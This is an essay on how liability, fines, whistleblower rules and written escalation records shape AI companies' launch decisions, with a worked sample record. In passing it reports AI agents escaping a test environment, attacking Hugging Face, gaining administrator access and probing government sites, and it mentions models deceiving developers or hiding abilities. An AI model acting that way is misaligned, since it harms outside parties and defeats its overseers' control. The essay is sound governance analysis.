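OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, according to The Wall Street Journal, or $5.7 million an hour. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of the maximum fine under California's SB 53 in about ten minutes. Outsiders don't know how much it would lose by delaying a launch. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a month's delay would cost it 2% of that month's revenue, the loss would be about $83 million.

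| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Chance of paying needed to outweigh an $83 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 10 minutes | Too small even if certain |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | Too small even if certain |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days | About 1 in 18 |

The hypothetical gain could be too high, because it counts revenue rather than profit and serving a new model costs a lot of money. It could also be too low, because customers who switch to a rival during the delay may stay there for years. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, the gain would have to be about 80 times smaller for the fine to outweigh it.

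Small fines can still make companies follow disclosure rules, because a company that breaks them saves only the cost of disclosing. If a risk summary takes two employees a week to write, leaving it out saves very little, and even a modest chance of a $1 million fine should persuade the company to publish it. The company can then launch the model on the original date, since the state laws don't forbid the launch.

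### Damages and personal liability

Lawsuits by victims can cost far more than the state fines, but a company deciding whether to launch has to discount that cost by the chance that anyone gets hurt. Suppose testers warn that a model might contribute to a disaster for which courts could award $2 billion, and that the victims would have an even chance of winning. Expected damages would exceed the $83 million gain only if the chance of the disaster were above about 1 in 12, so a chief executive who cared only about money would launch at a 5% risk.

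The same arithmetic gives a very different result for a warning about one user. If 1 in 300 of the users whom a company declines to report later attacks someone, and the company has a 10% chance of paying $50 million for each attack, every decision not to report costs about $17,000 in expected damages. A referral might cost $1,000 in staff time. Civil liability could therefore easily change how companies handle dangerous users, although it would also push them to report too many harmless ones.

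Damages also add no further deterrence once they exceed what a company can pay. If a disaster did $2 trillion of harm, a company worth $500 billion could cover at most a quarter of it, and its shareholders would have no financial reason to worry about the rest. Insurance might not cover the rest either. Four advocacy groups sued five AI developers in November 2026, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The groups are asking for a court order, which doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay.

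Making executives pay personally would change how they weigh deployment decisions, because an amount that is trivial for OpenAI could ruin one of them. Florida has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of "suppressing internal safety warnings" and of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and the surrender of profits. The penalties could be small or enormous, depending on whether a court counts one violation per policy or one per user.

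When directors are sued, their companies and insurers usually pay. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 American cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid out of their own pockets. Directors who know this have little to fear financially, though a trial can still take up their time and damage their reputations.

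### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

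OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

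The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI's reading may be defensible, but the company explained it publicly only when it released the model, and clarifying the rule a month earlier would have looked much better.

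Nobody has reported that an OpenAI employee objected to this release, and the advisory panel seems to have agreed with the decision to release, so the dispute isn't evidence of an override. It does show how hard it is to enforce a rule that the company both wrote and interprets. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official action on the complaint is publicly known.

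In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations of SB 53. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports on the three major releases that followed. OpenAI had assessed those models under its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

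This complaint looks stronger than the first, because a reader can check whether a report contains a tier. But the penalty would still be tiny. Even if a court treated each of the 12 missing tiers as a separate violation, OpenAI would earn enough to cover the maximum total fine in about two hours. The omission is a little surprising under the deterrence model, since assigning the tiers should have taken little effort. OpenAI may have thought its other assessments were enough, or doubted that anyone would enforce the rule.

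### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California acted after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the state sued on November 16.

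According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not apply to the attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead cites older laws on its title page, namely the state's Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part.

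The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. As with Anthropic's missing filters, it isn't known whether any employee noticed the problem and was overruled. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents.

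OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The remedies matter more than the choice of statute. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices. Losing those profits would reduce G directly, however large OpenAI becomes, whereas a fixed fine matters less as the company grows. A court order could also delay development, which a company in a race may fear more than a fine. But a judge would first have to work out which profits came from an unsafe experiment on an unreleased model, and there may be few.

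The attack also changed what OpenAI wanted from lawmakers. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Two pauses and a weakened promise

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, although no statute required it to. In August, it paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources toward safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability.

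The second pause came in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. President Trump said that week the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to expect a federal order.

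If a two-week pause in training delays the next model by two weeks, it costs almost $40 million under the earlier assumptions. That is about 40 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, so the fine can't explain the pauses. Other legal worries might, since lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down and California was investigating. OpenAI also had practical reasons to stop. California says that swarms of experimental agents had gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which would be a serious security problem whatever the law requires.

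Both pauses followed incidents that had become public, so they are better evidence that embarrassment and alarm can stop work than that a private internal warning can. They also applied to training, not to the sale of finished models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, within three weeks of announcing the first pause, despite rating the model's hacking ability as critical.

In 2026, Anthropic dropped the strict training threshold from its Responsible Scaling Policy, partly because competitors had made no such promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but it doesn't stop the developer from weakening its promises. Because a company can be fined for breaking a strict rule but not for loosening it, the company has some reason to promise less.

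Anthropic's argument about competitors also supports the case for legislation. Much of the cost of waiting comes from rivals who don't wait. If three-quarters of the hypothetical $83 million went to rivals, a rule that made them wait too would cut the cost to about $21 million. A 1 in 72 chance of paying a $1.5 billion fine would then be enough to outweigh the gain from not waiting, instead of 1 in 18. This works only if the rule binds every serious competitor, including those in China. Forlini reports that Altman called in September for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating an international slowdown.

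### What happened elsewhere when liability changed

The best evidence on liability and physical danger may come from industrial pollution. In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, because lower courts had followed different rules. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared plants that gained protection with plants that didn't, and found the protected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5–9%. The increase seemed to come from lower spending on pollution prevention, not higher production.

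That result suggests that companies respond to liability for harm to outsiders, but not dramatically. The effect on AI companies could be smaller, because it is much easier to trace chemicals in the ground to a factory than a crime to a chatbot. It could also be larger if a single lawsuit threatened the whole company.

Evidence on the personal liability of directors is harder to interpret. Nevada law protects directors and officers more than Delaware law does. Michal Barzuza and David Smith, in *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30–40% more likely to publish financial results that they later had to correct. Much of the difference seems to come from the kind of company that chooses Nevada, although they also found some evidence that the law itself encouraged misreporting. xAI's incorporation in Nevada therefore does not prove that its leaders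 planned to be careless, or that Nevada law made them so.

No known study has measured whether the Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand ruling made products safer. Such a study would be difficult because the ruling applied to every Delaware company at once, in June 2019, and the pandemic disrupted factories, hospitals and airlines less than a year later. A researcher could compare injuries or recalls at Delaware companies with those at similar companies chartered elsewhere. Counting new safety committees would be easier, but it would not measure whether they prevented harm.

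### Protecting whistleblowers and paying them

Rewards appear to work better than protection alone, at least against fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. Many health care frauds involve public funds, so whistleblowers there can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Other differences between health care and other industries may explain some of this large gap.

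Since 2010, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Some companies already faced similar incentives under state laws, so Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared them with companies for which the rewards were new. They estimated in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) that the program reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 12–22%. Researchers can count only detected fraud, and rewards should also increase detection, so the true deterrent effect might be larger.

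Legal protection without a financial reward has a weaker record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let employees of public companies challenge retaliation for reporting fraud. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) reviewed the first three years of decisions and found that only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage. Some of the claims were presumably weak, but an employee who knows that figure has reason to hesitate before relying on the law.

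These results don't fully apply to AI safety, because fraud is illegal and a dangerous release may not be. A share of the small state fines would also be a poor reward. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked at least $1.7 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Ten percent of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $150 million, which might also tempt people with weak cases.

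### Meta and the cost of knowing

Liability can also discourage a company from finding out about dangers. In 2021, Frances Haugen leaked internal Facebook research, including a finding that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Two years later, more than 40 states sued Meta over harm to young users. They used the company's own research to argue that it had known about the danger and misled the public, which would have been harder to argue if Meta had never done the research.

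The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that current and former employees had accused Meta of letting lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto research on children's safety in virtual reality after the Haugen leak. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. Both accounts could be true, because Meta could approve that many studies while its lawyers steered researchers away from the most dangerous questions.

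An AI company faces the same temptation with red-team reports, in which testers describe how they made a model misbehave. Each report may help the company fix a problem, but it may also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. Lawmakers can reduce the advantage of ignorance by requiring certain tests or by making companies liable for what they should have known, so that a company that didn't test would be in a worse position than one that did.

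### The paperwork objection

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies often set up compliance systems that look good to courts but do little to prevent misconduct. If judges reward companies for having a policy and a committee, companies will create them. Safety staff may then have less time to test models because they have to write about the tests.

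OpenAI's two frameworks give this objection some support. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework, not the one it wrote for regulators, as the foundation of its work, and says it includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI may keep the two separate simply because regulators want particular information in a particular form. But the split may also let it argue that promises made only in the Preparedness Framework aren't enforceable under SB 53. If the Midas Project is right about the missing tiers, the legal document has so far had little effect even on what OpenAI publishes, let alone on which models it releases.

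Yet some purely informational duties have made people safer. From 1998, American water suppliers had to report contaminants and violations to their customers every year, and larger suppliers had to mail the reports. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail the reports reduced their violations by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

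Publicity also improved workplace safety. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared the effects of penalties just above and just below that cutoff. After a press release, other workplaces nearby followed the rules better and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

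Direct inspections help too. California's workplace inspectors chose some high-hazard employers at random, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012) reports 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspectors could see an unguarded saw, and a water supplier can measure lead. AI testers can't yet measure the chance of a catastrophe nearly as well, so a company can publish a reassuring risk summary that outsiders can't easily check.

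The timing of safety documentation may matter more than the amount. A report published on launch day comes too late to affect the decision, unless executives wrote and argued over it beforehand. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to produce them yet. If a law required this documentation before training could continue, and someone outside the company could reject it, an unconvincing document would delay the company by weeks instead of losing it ten minutes' revenue.

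## How a company can escalate and record a misuse warning

A company can improve how it handles warnings without waiting for a new law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for staff who want to raise a concern. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had not published a complete policy by December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

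### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The first version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, from October 2024, had a serious gap because OpenAI sent concerns about business choices, including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. A tester's objection to a launch could therefore end up with the people who had planned the launch.

The January 2026 version is much better because it covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include features that could enable fraud. Staff can therefore raise a warning about a decision even if it is legal. OpenAI prefers that they do so in ordinary launch and safety discussions, but staff can go to the Compliance team at any time or use an anonymous line that Compliance runs. Compliance then consults experts. It may conclude that the right people are already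 dealing with the matter, or it may escalate the warning to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

Compliance's job is to check that the right people are deciding and that they have enough information. A chief executive who reads a warning, understands it and launches anyway would pass that check. The board hears about the warning only if Compliance thinks it should. OpenAI also aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such targets for safety concerns.

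Transformer criticized the earlier policy because it routed concerns through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Putting Compliance in charge may help, depending on whom Compliance reports to.

Anthropic's December 2025 policy was narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan. Under the July 2026 version of the scaling policy, Anthropic must also let staff report to an executive who does not answer to the scaling officer, and a board member must receive any report about that officer's conduct. The board member requirement may have changed little in practice, because the president, Daniela Amodei, was already a director.

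Anthropic's rules for informing the board are stronger than OpenAI's. Anthropic must document each report and its findings, and update the directors every quarter on all reports, including those it did not substantiate. But if the chief executive and the scaling officer follow every step and approve a dangerous model, nobody has breached the policy, so there is nothing to report.

Staff who disagree with such a decision can also object through the internal feedback that Anthropic collects on each risk report. The chief executive and scaling officer must pass this feedback on to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report. These procedures cover catastrophic risks, so they would not help an analyst worried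 about ordinary fraud.

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its release process, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers models rather than individual warnings. But OpenAI requires one review before staff use a model and another before customers do, and a tester could raise an objection at either. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A company that can do that could presumably also set a deadline for answering an employee's warning.

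OpenAI wants to eventually base these decisions on safety cases, which it describes as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Its first guidelines cover training, so they are better suited to a warning that a model might escape its test environment than to one that a feature would help scammers.

| | OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (January 2026) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | OpenAI's release reviews (November 2026) |
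|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a warning | Launch teams and managers, Compliance, or the anonymous line | The scaling officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer | Whoever conducts the review |
| Who decides | Whoever already had the decision, unless Compliance escalates it | The chief executive and the scaling officer | The chief executive or a delegate, under the 2025 Preparedness Framework |
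| Does the board learn of it? | If Compliance thinks it should | Every quarter for reported breaches; with each risk report for other feedback | Leadership briefs the safety committee on major releases |
| Does it cover a lawful but dangerous decision? | Yes | Only through feedback on risk reports, and only for catastrophic risks | Yes, if someone raises it when a model is under review |

### What METR could check at Anthropic

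Anyone can read these policies, but few outsiders have been able to check what happens inside the companies. The main exception is METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured.

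Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. That month, Anthropic began giving METR much more access (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Six METR staff got nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

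For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had more access, but the public still can't check much of the evidence behind their conclusions. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

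METR has still disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

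Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies don't yet make claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. She is probably right about the danger of losing control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. But it is much easier to check whether an analyst sent a recommendation on a certain day and whether anyone answered it. An evaluator with METR's access could pick 20 warnings at random and read the files, if the company had kept them.

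### Building the procedure

When an employee gives a warning, one named person should become its owner, responsible for getting it answered. The owner doesn't have to agree with the warning or have the power to act on it. GM's ignition switch problem had no owner for years, and neither did Shane Jones's report at Microsoft. The owner should be able to hand the warning over only to someone who accepts it in writing.

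The owner needs a deadline that falls before the harm could happen. Two working days seems reasonable for a launch, and a few hours for a user who may be about to attack someone. The company also has to settle in advance what happens if nobody decides in time. If the launch goes ahead by default, an executive can override a warning by not opening it. Holding the launch by default would cost the company money, so somebody will answer. For two days, it would also reverse the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced when they had to show that a launch was unsafe.

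The recommendation should reach the decision-maker in its author's own words. Managers can add comments, but they shouldn't edit the text or replace it with a summary. Thiokol's warning about cold joints lost all mention of temperature that way. A short form can help the author say what might happen, to whom, how she knows and how sure she is. The form must allow "I can't explain it yet" as an answer. Otherwise, it would exclude concerns like those of the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off.

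Whoever decides how to respond to a misuse warning should not run sales or public relations, or be responsible for meeting the launch date. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's public relations side made such a decision, which the company denies. A safety chief who never has to worry about revenue may delay products too readily, so the chief executive should keep the power to overrule the safety chief, but should have to sign any decision to do so.

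Anyone who overrides a warning should write down why, and what new fact would change the decision. Three sentences are often enough. The reasons have to address the evidence. A complaint about the person who gave the warning, such as "She objects to everything," doesn't count, because the deaf effect makes it easy to dismiss a warning by dismissing that person.

Software should then report any override of a serious warning to a board committee, without needing anyone's approval. The NASA managers who did not pass on Thiokol's objections may have sincerely thought the matter was settled, so a rule that relied on their judgment would not have helped. California's SB 53 requires something similar for anonymous reports, but only for those about catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53 itself.

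An override should also have a review date. Without one, overrides can become routine, as NASA's waivers did before Challenger. On the review date, someone should look for signs of harm instead of waiting for complaints, and the decision-maker should have to renew the override or end it. Reviews also give analysts a record of how often they were right, which they otherwise lack.

Finally, the person who wrote the warning needs someone outside the company to turn to. OpenAI tells staff that they may go to public authorities at any time without notifying the company. But Transformer reports that whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and then try the official channel before they approach the press or legislators.

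Employees who report internally first risk retaliation. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers also reported internally first, so we would expect internal reporters to make up most of the cases even if they faced no extra risk. But if the two groups were comparable, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest, possibly because a company can only punish whistleblowers it knows about. For misuse warnings that fit no regulator's remit, a company could hire an independent ombudsman who can read the file and write directly to the board committee.

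### A sample record

Suppose a company plans to launch a feature on Monday, March 8, 2027, that lets its AI assistant make phone calls in any voice a user uploads. Five days earlier, an analyst tests it with 50 scripts in which the caller pretends to be a bank employee or a relative in trouble. The assistant completes 41 of these calls, which fraudsters have until now had to make themselves.

| Part of the record | Entry |
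|---|---|
| Warning, March 3, 10:15 | "This makes phone scams much cheaper. It completed 41 of my 50 test calls in cloned voices. I'm confident about the calls, less so about how many people would lose money." |
| Recommendation | "Delay three weeks, until we can check that the voice belongs to the user." |
| Owner | Head of misuse response, who accepted it on March 3 at 11:00 |
| Deadline | March 5, 17:00. The launch waits if nobody has decided by then. |
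| Product team's comment | "Three weeks would cost us about $1.5 million. Rivals already clone voices." |
| Decision, March 5, 15:30 | The chief safety officer overrides the recommendation. Launch on March 8, with a limit of 20 calls a day per account. |
| Reasons | "Voice cloning is easy to get elsewhere, so a delay would prevent little fraud. The limit makes large scams impractical. I'd reverse this if we confirmed 10 cases." |
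| Author's reply | "I still recommend delay. Rivals clone voices, but they don't place the calls. Someone with 50 accounts could make 1,000 calls a day." |
| Notice to the board | The system sent the full record to the safety committee on March 5 at 16:00. |
| Outside channel | The system sent the author the ombudsman's contact details on March 5. |
| Review, March 22 | Four confirmed cases. The feature stays. The owner will look for linked accounts. Next review June 21. |

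The chief safety officer's decision is defensible, but the analyst's reply exposes a weakness in it, which is that the limit applies to accounts and not to people. A director who read the file on Friday evening could ask how many accounts one person can open, and might get an answer before Monday. Having only four confirmed cases two weeks later doesn't show that the analyst was wrong, because most victims wouldn't know whose software had called them.

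OpenAI's policy would cover this warning, since it mentions features that could enable fraud. But even if OpenAI applied its 30-day target for misconduct reports, the update could come 25 days after the launch. Anthropic's process for reporting breaches would not cover the warning.

The same record would work for a warning about a dangerous user, with deadlines in hours instead of days. It should also state which referral criteria the reviewers applied and what should happen if the user comes back under another name. Few people should have access to the record, because it would contain private conversations about someone who may be harmless.

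### Why staff learn not to write things down

The main objection is that a written warning can become evidence. If the phone scams ruin a thousand pensioners, their lawyers will show a jury the first sentence of the analyst's warning. A cautious general counsel might prefer that she had raised it in conversation, and GM even taught its staff to avoid the word "defect". Staff will also write less and choose vaguer words once they notice that their memos turn up in lawsuits, or that a lawyer calls whenever they use the word "dangerous".

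The objection is partly right. Suppose staff give 100 serious warnings a year, and executives follow 40 of them when there are no written records. Each overridden warning has a 5% chance of leading to harm that costs the company $20 million, and a damning memo adds $3 million to the cost of each case. Leaving aside the cost of delays, the company then saves money by keeping records only if they lead executives to follow at least 8 more warnings a year. If executives followed no more warnings than before, keeping records would cost the company about $9 million a year. The public would benefit if executives followed even one more good warning, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

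But having no record is also a legal risk. People remember warnings and mention them in chat messages, so a company that discourages formal records may end up with only hasty and angry ones. If OpenAI's account of the Tumbler Ridge dispute is true, a signed decision from June 2025 would be the best evidence it could offer. Boeing's directors won dismissal of the door-plug suit in 2026 largely because their minutes showed them working on safety.

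Destroying records is worse than never having made them. In *Epic v. Google*, Google let employees' chats auto-delete while it had a duty to keep evidence. The judge told jurors in 2023 they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and Google lost. At OpenAI, breaking a legal hold (an order to preserve records for a case) or using unapproved communication channels counts as misconduct.

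Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, but that it does not protect the underlying facts. The analyst could refuse to hand over the letter she wrote to the general counsel, but she would still have to answer if asked under oath whether the assistant completed 41 scam calls. Copying a lawyer on a message about a launch date doesn't make the message privileged, because the launch date is a business question.

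Privilege can also keep a warning from the people it is supposed to reach. A company can lose privilege by showing a document to outsiders, which gives it a reason to withhold files from an evaluator. Anthropic allows itself to redact material even from external reviewers if sharing it would endanger the legal right to keep it confidential, though it expects this to be uncommon. A company that uses a privileged record to prove its good faith generally has to give up the privilege.

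A sensible compromise is to keep two documents. The warning, the decision and the reasons go into an ordinary business record, which the company should assume a court will read. Advice about liability goes into a separate letter from a lawyer, who has no power to edit the business record. Training can also help staff write accurately. For example, "Completed 41 of 50 test calls" is more useful to an executive than "this will be a bloodbath" and gives a plaintiff less to use against the company.

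Lawmakers could go further and keep some warnings out of court. Since 2005, a federal law has protected certain reports that American hospitals make to patient safety organizations, so that staff will describe mistakes frankly. A similar rule for AI companies might produce franker warnings, but it would also deprive victims of some of their best evidence, and companies could use it to hide indefensible overrides. The rule would therefore make sense only if a regulator could still read everything.

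### Delays, false alarms and the board's time

If a warning comes five days before a launch, waiting two days for a decision costs little, but following a recommendation to delay the launch costs more. If each three-week delay costs $1.5 million and 1 warning in 10 is right, a company that followed every warning would spend $15 million for each harm it prevented. That is worth spending to prevent a $50 million wave of fraud, but not a $2 million one. The decision-maker therefore needs the power to reject a warning, and the procedure should make it quick to reject a weak one.

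Some people will abuse the automatic pause. An engineer who dislikes a product could file a warning the day before every launch. Limiting the pause to two days and to claims of serious harm should contain most of the abuse. Publishing each employee's share of false alarms would contain it better, but it would also discourage everyone else from reporting a serious danger they were only 20% sure of, even though a risk that high is well worth reporting.

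Directors don't have time to review every overridden warning in full. If executives override 60 serious warnings a year, a committee that meets quarterly would have 15 files to review at each meeting, which would take five hours at 20 minutes per file. The committee could instead get a list with one line for each override, and discuss in full only those in which someone might die or many people might lose money. Managers would then have a reason to rate warnings as less severe than they are. To catch this, someone who doesn't report to those managers could randomly pick three of the files not set for full discussion and give them to the directors to read.

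A company could also use the same list to compile the yearly figures on warnings that AI companies don't yet publish. AIWI says Anthropic has informally told METR how much its staff use its reporting system. A company could publish such figures without revealing anything about any user or model, though for the first few years it would probably look worse than rivals that didn't publish theirs.
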